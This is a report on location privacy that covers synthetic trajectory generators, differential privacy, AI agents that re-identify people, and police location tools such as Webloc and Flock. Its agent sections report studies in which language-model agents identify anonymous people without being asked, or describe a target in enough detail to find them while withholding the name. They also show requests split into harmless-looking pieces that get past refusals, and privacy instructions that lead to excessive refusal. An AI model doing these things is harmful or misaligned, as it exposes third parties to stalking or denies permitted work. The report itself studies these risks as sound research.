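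One of those three, LSTM-TrajGAN, looks far worse in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* by Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026). Using data from the same source, Foursquare visits in New York, they could tell with 98.5% accuracy whether someone's trace had been used to make the released file. This doesn't conflict with the result from Bouras and colleagues, who tested whether traces used for training could be identified. LSTM-TrajGAN produces its output by altering real traces fed in after training, and Cherigui and colleagues tested for those. The altered traces stayed so close to the originals that measuring the distance between them was enough. The searcher needed only the released file and the target's real trace, and a version that knew only a quarter of the target's visits was right more than 80% of the time.

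The LSTM-TrajGAN paper tested the method's privacy by training another program on real traces to recognise users. That program was 94% accurate on real traces and 46% accurate on traces altered by LSTM-TrajGAN. When Cherigui and colleagues trained it on altered traces instead, its accuracy on altered traces rose to 76%.

Developers' own tests call for the same caution. *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports that an attack on its synthetic traces succeeded only 50% to 60% of the time. As described, though, the attack involved telling real traces from synthetic ones, so its low success rate shows that the synthetic traces are realistic. A test for copying would have to compare real traces used in training with real traces that were not.

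*Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Dataset of Individual Daily Trajectories for City-Scale Mobility Analytics* (Ozaki, Susuta and colleagues, 2025) generates synthetic trajectories from hourly counts of trips between small areas, so the program never receives individual traces that it could memorise. The phone company KDDI supplies the counts, with low ones removed. Some of the researchers work for GEOTRA, which sells the resulting data to Japanese cities and companies. The counts can still leak information in the ways that Diffix's and Google's critics described, and the method offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. It also produces only single days, which is enough to plan a bus route but not to study how one person's week repeats, the purpose of YJMob100K.

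### Protecting a whole trace

Differential privacy can cover synthetic traces too. During training, the developers limit how much any one trace can change the program and add noise to each adjustment. This avoids the repeated-visit problem because the guarantee covers the whole trace, including every night at home.

Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, trained three kinds of program with differential privacy on two public datasets and scored the results on eleven measures of usefulness. Even with an ε of 10, a loose privacy limit, the results lost too much usefulness for most practical purposes, especially on the smaller dataset. The programs generated only the places along a route, without times.

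The researchers also found a similar loss with PrivTrace, an older method that learns how often people move from one area to another, adds noise to those figures and generates random journeys from them. Mishra and colleagues had left PrivTrace out because its running time grows with the cube of the number of squares. That is a real obstacle with 40,000 squares, but merging them into two-kilometre squares would cut that part of the work by a factor of about 4,000. Someone could therefore run the missing test on a coarser version of the Japanese data.

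*SoK* (2024), a review with the same lead author as the 2025 study, found that several published methods for protecting traces rest on faulty proofs of differential privacy, and that later work had built on them. Anyone assessing such a method should therefore check its proof as well as its results.

So the 2025 and 2026 results don't justify releasing detailed traces, although they rule out less than Mishra and colleagues do. Buchholz and colleagues think formal privacy guarantees are feasible now for large datasets and narrow uses. A prediction contest like the one YJMob100K served could also avoid releasing traces at all by having contestants send in their programs and get back only a score. LY Corporation already kept the raw data on its own servers and had outside researchers' analyses run there, but for a contest it would have to check what each program does with the traces.

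## Agent tests: refusals, instructions and tool limits

Noise, rounding and query limits act on data before it reaches a searcher. They can't help with the invented "Who is this?" request, because the user already has the coordinates and the maps are public. Only the agent can then stop the inference. Its model may refuse, the company running it may instruct it not to identify people, or its tools may leave out information it needs.

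Three studies from 2026 tested how readily agents identify people, and two of them also tested agents given protective instructions. The studies used interviews, online posts, film ratings and small tables rather than raw coordinates, so applying their results to location traces is an inference. The Swiss agent provides more direct evidence, because it named people from coordinates despite whatever safeguards its commercial model had.

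### Identification that nobody requested

Suppose a haulage firm gives an agent two files, one with its drivers' names and shifts and one with anonymous complaints about depots. The firm wants to know whether long shifts lead to more complaints. The agent needs both files to answer, but it doesn't need to work out who complained. It might still identify someone if only one driver starts at 4 a.m. at a certain depot.

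Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, built a test called InferLink. Each case has two ten-row tables, one of identified people and one of anonymous records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of them rare enough to single that person out. In a third of the cases the shared attributes are places and times, such as when someone starts work or enters a restricted area.

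The researchers gave three models the same tables with three different requests. The results for places and times, out of 20 cases each, were:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis, no request to identify anyone | 5 linked | 5 linked | 14 linked |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 8 linked | 18 linked, 0 refused | 17 linked, 1 refused |
| Find one specified person | 12 linked, 4 refused | 13 linked, 5 refused | 19 linked, 0 refused |

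Claude 4.5 usually identified the anonymous person even when the user had asked for something else. No model refused a request for ordinary analysis, because nothing in the request was objectionable.

GPT-5 found fewer people when the user specified a target because it refused some of those requests. It refused 5 of 20 cases when the shared attributes were places and times, but only 1 of 20 when they were personal traits. Ko and colleagues suspect that places and times combined with a target look like tracking, which safety training teaches models to avoid. Five refusals are weak evidence, although o4-mini showed a similar pattern. If this explanation is right, the training may not prevent models from answering "Who is this?", which specifies no target. GPT-5 refused none of the 20 cases with that request.

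Finding a match among ten rows is also far easier than finding one person in a city. Ko and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,000 people's Netflix film ratings. The agent received a few of one person's ratings, with some of the stars wrong and the dates off by up to three weeks, and had to pick out that person's record. The task resembles searching coded phone records for a colleague's trace using slightly misremembered sightings. Given two ratings, GPT-5 chose the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a matching method researchers designed by hand in 2008 and 53% for Claude 4.5.

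In the third setting, everyday use of AI, an agent with web access had to name people from redacted interviews and chat logs. It identified six scientists from interviews about their work, and one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations. In an earlier test, it had identified ten people from 40 old search-engine histories. The researchers had chosen those histories for their repeated mentions of places, jobs and interests, so the result doesn't show how often such a search would succeed.

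### How far protective instructions help

Companies that build products on a language model can give it standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Ko and colleagues wrote one that forbade the agent to match anonymous records with named people and told it to offer group statistics instead. They then repeated the InferLink cases and scored how well the agent completed each task. These are the averages over all kinds of clue, without and then with the instruction:

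| Request | GPT-5: linked | GPT-5: task score (of 100) | Claude 4.5: linked | Claude 4.5: task score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 13% → 0% | 87 → 77 | 77% → 7% | 97 → 92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 85% → 0% | 85 → 79 | 92% → 7% | 98 → 82 |
| Find one specified person | 85% → 2% | 87 → 82 | 98% → 3% | 99 → 45 |

Ko and colleagues attribute Claude 4.5's fall from 99 to 45 to excessive refusal, but the instruction was partly meant to make the agent refuse to find a specified person. The harm to legitimate work is easier to see in the first row, where nobody wanted an identification and scores fell by 5 to 10 points. That loss seems modest given that the instruction removed nearly all the unrequested links.

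The instruction had an unusual advantage, however, because it told the agent to expect one file of identified people and one of anonymous people, which is exactly how the researchers had built the test. Coordinates pasted into a chat are not labeled this way, and they might be the user's own.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested a shorter, more general instruction against users who openly asked for a name. They wrote 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told 15 combinations of models and settings to identify the speaker. The five best combinations succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. The study doesn't report a separate refusal rate for this test, but refusals clearly weren't much of an obstacle.

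The defence tests used 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, so the success rates start much higher. One defence was an instruction to the model not to identify anyone or help others do so. The others changed the interview, either by masking the names of places and organisations or by replacing identifying details with plausible false ones.

| Model | No defence | Names masked | False details | Privacy instruction |
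|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 82% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (most reasoning) | 95% | 79% | 46% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97% | 85% | 57% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 81% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 35% | 15% | 48% |
| Average of 12 combinations | 75% | 62% | 34% | 22% |

The instruction had the largest average effect, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped giving correct names, and the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash still gave them half the time. The instruction had no effect on Llama 4 Maverick.

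Masking names did little because an ordinary description of someone's job, project and dates was often enough. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, much as Gemini had not been misled by some of the edited photographs. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find the most revealing phrases. Deleting those phrases, less than 3% of the text, lowered the average to 35%.

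### A withheld name can still be a finding

In 37% of the answers that obeyed the privacy instruction by withholding a name, the right name had already appeared in the agent's search results. In 58% of them, the agent still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for the user to finish the search. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a perfect score, had found the right name in 62% of the interviews and nearly always described the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra had found it in 18% and usually returned an empty answer.

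The same could easily happen with a location trace. An agent might decline to name a phone's owner but report that the phone spends its nights at a particular detached house and its weekdays at a particular school, which is all a stalker would need. An instruction about location would therefore have to cover home addresses and routines as well as names, and a test of it would have to examine both the agent's searches and its final answer.

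The agent's operator writes its instructions. A company can use them to protect people from its customers and from identifications nobody requested, but someone who builds an agent to find people will leave those protections out.

### What web search adds

Wen and Li ran four of the models with and without a search tool. Three of the four, all open-weight models that anyone can download, identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from memory when they had no search tool. Two of these, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five combinations that identified 47% to 48% with search.

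A model is more likely to have learned about these speakers than about most people, because they included many journalists, filmmakers, company founders and professors, all of whom had promoted themselves online. It is much less likely to have learned who lives at an ordinary address, so an agent that starts from coordinates probably depends more on search. Removing the search tool might protect people better in that case than it did in this study, though nobody has tested that.

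The agents' main difficulty was finding the right page. When the speaker's name appeared anywhere in the search results, they answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the best combination found the name for only 53% of the speakers. Success also varied with how much information people in each profession leave online. Counting only answers they labelled as confident, the models identified 51% of professors on average and 6% of actors, who share their film credits with a large cast.

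### Searching for thousands of people

Results from Lermen and colleagues suggest that improper requests no longer take hours of work each, so providers may have less reason to accept that some will get through. Their agent searched the web to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from their posts, with direct identifiers removed. It named 67% of the users correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The users had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

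The researchers also built a system that compares whole collections of profiles. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles, it looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of them, compared with 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models. The share it found fell only slowly as the number of accounts grew. With 90% of matches correct, it found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

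Someone searching for many people at once needs to know which answers to trust, since most of the people in a real dataset may be impossible to find. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a similar system for Reddit would still find 9% of the possible matches, with 90% of its answers right, if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match. That would require it to wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The estimate rests on the system having made no mistakes with the 5,000 such accounts in the test. That is a good result, but 5,000 accounts are too few to establish an error rate of one in a million.

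Models' confidence labels also help a searcher. For six of the combinations with search in the interview study, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models labelled as confident.

### Why a location request hides its purpose

"What building is this?" is a harmless question that a tourist, a courier or someone sorting old photographs might ask. None of the three lookups in the invented request mentioned a person either. The purpose was visible only because the user combined the points and asked who the person was.

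A user who asks about each place separately never reveals that purpose. Lermen and colleagues' own system works by summarising, searching and ranking, which models routinely do for other reasons, so they doubt that providers can reliably block this kind of misuse. In a preliminary study of real interviews, Wen and Li found that requests that never stated the aim of identifying anyone still led to the identification of 27 of the 43 people they could verify.

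Query auditing has the same problem with counts, because two harmless questions can together expose one household. A provider could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but it would have to keep and analyse everyone's questions about places, including those about their homes and the clinics they visit. It still wouldn't see questions the user put to another company's model or typed into a map website.

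Judging requests by their wording can also lead an agent to refuse legitimate ones. Someone who asks "Who lives at this address?" may be a neighbour with a misdelivered parcel or a paramedic with an unconscious patient. Someone who uploads three weeks of coordinates and asks for the home address may be checking what their own running app reveals. An agent that refused all these requests would be much less useful, and a patient stalker could still avoid refusal by asking about one building at a time.

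### What the providers' rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to track a person without consent by monitoring their location or movements, including "through analysis of previously collected data". This would cover a broker's file of old location traces as well as a live signal. The policy separately forbids identifying or locating people from anonymous activity, or compiling dossiers on them, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy, last recorded a change in October 2026.

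Consent and purpose decide most cases under these rules, and the model usually can't verify either. The policy allows tracking that people have agreed to, journalism, and the analysis of aggregated or anonymised data, unless the real purpose is forbidden. A user might call a location file with names replaced by codes anonymised, even though its traces can reveal where people live. Anthropic also says it may agree on different restrictions with some government customers.

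Users are responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists monitoring people's movements "without notification or consent" as an example of forbidden surveillance. The company monitors use of its models and can warn, slow down or suspend users who break the rules.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". This plausibly covers working out a stranger's home address and daily routine. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out mass surveillance and promises to safeguard people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". That promise fits the user better than the target, because a person whom a stalker is trying to find isn't interacting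 with the AI.

These policies give a company grounds to close an account, but they don't show how often its models refuse. They are also hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash did about as well as the best proprietary models in the interview study, so a searcher who avoids the providers no longer has to use a much weaker agent.

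### Limits built into the tools

A tool can enforce a limit even if the model ignores its instructions, because the model receives only what the tool returns. For example, a database that holds no exact addresses cannot return one, however the request is worded.

One option is to round coordinates before the agent sees them. An agent that helps a council plan bus routes could receive each position rounded to a square kilometre and still compare districts. The squares may need to be larger, though. Krumm had to round car tracks to squares five kilometres wide before every rule for finding homes failed. Rounding also works only if the agent can get the points solely through the tool. If a user pastes exact coordinates into the conversation, the map tool can at most withhold the house number, but couriers and emergency dispatchers need that number.

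An operator can also leave out tools that look up residents. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026), a Harvard review of the risks of combining language models with GIS, proposes a fixed list of the tools an agent may call. If that list includes a general web search, the agent can still find the directory page the operator meant to exclude. Filtering the search results may not prevent this, because facts tend to appear in more than one place. Wen and Li removed every result from the Reddit forum where their speakers had introduced themselves, and the best models still named nearly half of the speakers.

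Permissions can also be tied to a purpose. Subramanian and Jain imagine an agent that plans evacuation routes during a flood, using road closures, traffic speeds and the density of emergency calls. Its permission could cover only those data, for the flooded area, until the emergency ends. If a user then asked where a particular phone was each night, the data tool would reject the query without guessing why the user wanted to know. The review proposes storing such conditions with each dataset in a form that software can check at every query, and limiting access based on the user's job. A user could still lie about the purpose when requesting permission, and combining permitted answers could reveal something about one person.

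The tool could require human approval before it returns data about a single person. This suits rare cases, such as a search for a missing hiker. It would work badly if a reviewer had to approve dozens of calls from an agent one by one, because people soon stop reading such requests. Reviewers could make a more meaningful decision if they approved access to one person's data for a stated period and reason. When a life is at risk, the system could allow access immediately and require a review afterwards.

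Subramanian and Jain label their proposed controls on location inference, data use and agents' tools as "not field-tested", and they found few real-world evaluations of such controls in the literature up to January 2026, so it is unknown how well they would work. The limits also bind only agents whose operators choose to adopt them. They look most useful inside organisations that hold sensitive traces, where staff must use the organisation's own tools to reach the data.

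Checking that staff use those tools properly requires a record of their queries, but Subramanian and Jain point out that a log of location queries can reveal the same movements that the controls were meant to protect. Most proposals make the log less detailed or restrict who can read it, but the review found no test of whether that would stop a determined insider.

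## Police location databases: access rules and search logs

Most of the safeguards described so far try to stop users from learning about one person. Police buy location databases to learn about specific people, so adding noise or refusing such questions, as Diffix did, would defeat the purpose. The remaining safeguards are rules on who may search and why, and a log of searches that somebody can review later. These have been tested in two American products: Webloc, which tracks phones, and Flock Safety's network of licence-plate cameras.

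### Webloc: phone locations from apps and advertising

Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies and data brokers, with an advertising ID, a code that distinguishes one phone from another. Webloc lets police and intelligence agencies search these records. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced it in 2020, and Penlink has sold it since the two companies merged in 2023.

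The fullest public account is *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It cites a 2021 proposal in which a reseller offered El Salvador's police a constantly updated stream of records from 500 million devices. According to a 2023 document from an American contract, the records go back three years. An analyst can follow one phone or list every phone that was in a chosen area.

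Webloc also infers where each phone's owner lives and works by mapping where the phone usually is at night and during the day. Krumm's rules for car tracks rely on much the same habits. The map shows an advertising ID instead of a name. To identify the person, which the proposal describes as vital, an agency can look up who lives at the address or use one of the many businesses that link advertising IDs to names and phone numbers.

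Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc to look for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries. The phone identifiers repeatedly appeared at one apartment after the crimes, and the police also found the bar where their suspect worked. They had bought the system for sex trafficking investigations, but used it to investigate stolen cigarettes worth thousands of dollars and to monitor protests.

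Webloc's customers in the United States include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and police in Dallas, Baltimore County and Durham, North Carolina. ICE's contract for the year from September 2025 is worth up to $2.3 million and also includes Tangles, a companion product that searches social media. Hungarian domestic intelligence has used Webloc since at least 2022, the first confirmed use of such a system in Europe.

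The evidence for the American customers is strong because it comes mostly from contracts and other public records. The Hungarian finding is based on documents and anonymous sources that the journalist Szabolcs Panyi obtained, and Citizen Lab reviewed some of the documents. Citizen Lab also sent 96 freedom of information requests to European authorities, but none of the responses confirmed a customer. Of the 44 British police forces it asked, 39 would neither confirm nor deny using Webloc.

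Webloc's capabilities are less certain. Citizen Lab worked mainly from sales proposals, specifications and release notes dated 2021 to 2023, along with a less detailed brochure from 2025. It could not assess how many phones the system covers today or how accurate the locations are.

### Penlink's reply

Penlink (2026) told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the report contains "significant inaccuracies and mischaracterizations". Its most specific correction, in an earlier reply to Citizen Lab, was that Webloc holds only locations and device identifiers, not age, gender or interests. Citizen Lab could not verify this, and the 2025 brochure says the product "generates demographic insights".

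Penlink says its suppliers collect locations through software inside apps, with users' consent, and filter out sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. The filter may hide a visit to a clinic but not a home or an ordinary workplace, so it would not have prevented the inferences in Tucson. The consent is also doubtful, because someone who lets a weather app use their location may not know that police could search it. Citizen Lab thinks such consent is unlikely to be valid under European data protection law.

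The company also says it vets foreign customers and refuses to work with countries with a history of disregarding civil liberties. Citizen Lab reports that Hungary bought six Webloc licences in March 2026, and that Hungarian intelligence collection has no judicial oversight.

### Asking for evidence in ordinary language

Penlink also sells AI assistants to investigators. One of them, CoAnalyst, works inside PLX, the company's system for analysing communications and other evidence. According to *CoAnalyst for PLX* (Ziola and Levy, 2026), the assistant finds patterns and summarises the data, while investigators check the findings and make the decisions.

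CoAnalyst360 is closer to the agents in the earlier cases. An investigator types a request, and the software splits it into tasks and gives each to a specialised agent. Penlink lists call records, plate readers, location data and public records among its sources. These would let an agent combine traces with registers, as the Swiss agent did, without finding the data first.

These descriptions come from the seller, include no test results and do not mention Webloc. Hungary bought licences for CoAnalyst and Webloc in the same round, but this doesn't mean that one can search the other.

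An assistant like this makes a search log harder to interpret, because one question may lead to dozens of lookups, and CoAnalyst360 can save a request and run it every morning. The log needs to record both the question and the lookups so that a reviewer can see what the officer wanted and whose records the agents opened. Penlink advertises a full audit trail of who did what, when and why, but also says that the models do not store prompts or answers. The platform would need to keep the prompts and answers somewhere else for reviewers.

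### What Flock's logs record

Flock Safety has more than 120,000 roadside cameras in the United States that together record 20 billion license plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). An officer can search a plate number without a warrant to see where the car has been. Police can also look up the plate's registered owner, so they don't have to re-identify the location trace.

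Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) says that every search leaves a permanent record of who searched for what, when and why. The record may deter officers who expect someone to read it, and it can help a reviewer detect misuse. But it cannot block an improper search, because the officer sees the car's location before anyone reads the entry. To block one, the system would have to withhold the result until the officer met some condition, such as getting a judge's approval.

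### How improper searches came to light

In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that authorities had accused at least 50 officers of misusing license plate readers or charged them with it. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, says 26 of the officers allegedly spied on partners, former partners, those women's new partners or women they wanted to meet.

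A police chief in Georgia kept texting his former girlfriend about where she had been. He eventually told her that he had used Flock, and she believed he had done so only once. Months later she entered her plate number on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles search logs released under public records laws. The logs showed that he had looked up her car and her daughter's roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Having his searches logged had not deterred him. State investigators arrested him, and he died before a trial.

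Others have found improper searches in different ways:

- Police in Savannah, Georgia, learned of misuse through Flock's own audit tool. The department fired six employees, as Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report.
- Reporters noticed unusual patterns in a Florida department's audit data, which led to the arrest of a deputy for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. The case appears in Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.
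- A routine audit in Chandler, Arizona, turned up its first unexplained anomaly in three years. The city then stopped using the cameras, according to City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers* (2026).

In 2025 the Illinois secretary of state ordered an audit after his office said that Texas police had illegally searched Illinois data for a woman in an abortion-related matter. Flock, the license plate reader company, replied that the police were looking for a missing person and that no charges followed, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. A log that records a search may not establish its purpose. The secretary of state said the audit also found that a pilot programme with the federal border agency had broken Illinois law and that Flock's leadership had not known about the programme.

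Flock says misuse is rare. Its 46 cases amount to about 1 per 3,000 of its 140,000 active users, but they cover only officers who were caught. Some experts quoted in the Post's investigation suspect that many logs go unread.

Deterring misuse also depends on a penalty. After a prosecutor complained about an Idaho sheriff to the state's attorney general, the sheriff spent weeks looking up his wife's car, often more than once a day. He later resigned but faced no charges, partly because Idaho law doesn't make misuse of plate readers a crime in itself. At least eight states do, and 13 require police to audit such searches.

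### Why a vague reason weakens a review

Suppose a department runs 3,000 searches a month, and one officer makes 45 of them to track a former partner. A reviewer who reads 50 random entries has about an even chance of seeing one of the 45. If its stated reason is "investigation", it will look like the others. Sorting the log by license plate works better, since 45 searches for one car stand out. But a detective on a murder case might also search for one car 45 times, so the reviewer still needs a stated reason that can be checked against a case file.

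Many police search logs don't include specific reasons for searches. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, obtained their police department's log and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case. Even a more specific reason can be false. A Wisconsin officer accused of checking whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic had labelled his searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.

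Flock has since replaced the free-text search reason with a list of approved reasons, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The list makes entries easier to sort, but officers can choose a false reason as easily as they could type one, and they can no longer add details that might reveal misuse.

The same site quotes a police reply saying that, since 11 December 2025, Flock's network logs have left out officers' names and plate numbers to protect officers and active investigations. This concern is reasonable, because suspects can learn from a public log of plates that the police are looking for them. But the woman in Georgia discovered the searches only because she could look up her plate. An independent auditor with access to the full log could check for misuse without publishing anyone's plate.

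### What Flock changed in 2026

Flock's chief executive announced new safeguards about a week after the Post's investigation (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). The first two in this table become compulsory for police by the end of 2026.

| Change | What it can do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A case code for every search | Makes a false reason easier to detect | An officer could enter an unrelated case |
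| Software that flags unusual searches | Detects repeated searches for one plate | A single improper search may look normal |
| Lockout after abnormal searches | Prevents further searches until a review | The reviewer may be the person at fault |
| Limits on the offences for which outside agencies can search | Blocks searches a city doesn't want to support | An officer could select a different offence |
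| Storage for 7 days by default, down from 30 | Limits how much history a search returns | Cities can keep data for longer |

A practical weakness of the lockout is that in some towns the police chief administers the system. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct after finding that the detective, who had investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock, had made similar searches. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that Flock was still considering lockouts, although Langley announced that the company will introduce them.

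Case codes and automatic flagging had been optional, and only about a third of agencies had turned on the flagging. Flock does not disclose what counts as abnormal because it thinks disclosure would help officers avoid detection. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project therefore wants evidence that the software works before anyone relies on it in place of human audits. The Institute for Justice (2026), a civil liberties law firm, argues, however, that understaffed auditors can't review the records effectively.

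Deleting scans sooner is a more direct way to prevent someone from inferring a driver's routine. A month of scans can show where a car goes on four successive Tuesdays, while a week of scans covers only one. But an officer who searches every few days can still build up the longer history, as the chief in Georgia could have done.

Langley defends the seven-day period by saying that over 90% of searches without a full plate number take place within a week. That figure leaves out searches for a known plate, the kind a stalker would make. Existing customers also keep their current storage periods. Los Angeles police have a contract that guarantees five years, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (2026).

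### Limits on the brokers

Another way to protect people is to restrict the data before it reaches a police database. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, finalised orders against the location data companies Gravy Analytics, its subsidiary Venntel, and Mobilewalla.

The FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics and Venntel had sold location data without verifying that people had consented to its commercial and government uses. The FTC's order bars them from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Mobilewalla had collected data from the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a person sees, including auctions it didn't win. It may now collect auction data only to take part in the auctions, and it may not sell sensitive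 location data, including data that reveals where someone lives.

The Mobilewalla order comes closer to preventing the use of location data to infer where people live, while the exceptions in the other order could still allow sales to police. Both orders bind only the companies they name. Citizen Lab could not trace Webloc's current suppliers, so outsiders can't easily check Penlink's statement that these suppliers follow the FTC's requirements.

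The FTC has also rejected a common defence of the trade, that advertising IDs are anonymous, because many businesses link them to names and addresses. Los Angeles police, for example, described the data they used as "commercially available anonymized data" when asked about Webloc.

### Demanding data and buying it

American police generally need a warrant to demand a person's phone location records from a company. The Supreme Court established this for phone operators' records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and on 29 June 2026 it extended the reasoning to data collected by apps.

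The new case began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data about phones inside a virtual boundary. Google first supplied records without names for phones within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The police narrowed the list in stages, and Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

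In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a majority of the Supreme Court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, even though the data covered only about two hours and Chatrie had let Google collect it. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a lower court, so it is still unclear whether police can write a geofence warrant that satisfies the Constitution.

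The ruling may have little effect on Google, which now stores location histories on users' devices. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps still collect location data, so police will normally need a warrant to demand data from those apps too.

Agencies that use Webloc buy access to location data instead of demanding it, often without a warrant. Chatrie does not settle whether they may do this without one. Critics can point out that the majority refused to treat ordinary app use as giving up privacy. Agencies can reply that the case concerned data police "demand", whereas a broker sells willingly. The ruling also leaves open whether police need a warrant to search records from license plate cameras, which record cars on public roads.

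In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security found that several of its agencies, including ICE, had violated federal law when they bought phone location data. ICE said it had stopped using such data late that year, but bought Webloc in 2025. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into these purchases.

Courts may rarely get a chance to examine these searches. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none gave an example of a court record that mentioned Tangles, the product Penlink sells with Webloc. If police use location data to find a suspect and then rely on other evidence in court, the defendant may never learn about the search.

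### Fast access or a judge's approval

The strongest argument for easy access is speed. Langley says Flock detected more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026, and police used the network to search for the suspect in a shooting at Brown University. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, argues that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to an active threat. The benefits are real but hard to measure, because the companies' totals don't show how many cases police would have solved without the data.

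Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, objects that officers decide whom to search for and when, and he wants judges to decide instead. Under a warrant requirement, the chief in Georgia would have had to invent a case and present it to a judge before his first search. Instead, the victim found hundreds of searches afterwards.

American law already allows searches without a warrant in emergencies, which should cover a kidnapped child but might not cover a stolen car. Officers also use Flock millions of times a month, far more than judges could review individually. A narrower warrant requirement could let officers check immediately whether a camera has just recorded a stolen car, but make them get a warrant to retrieve the past movements of a particular person's car.
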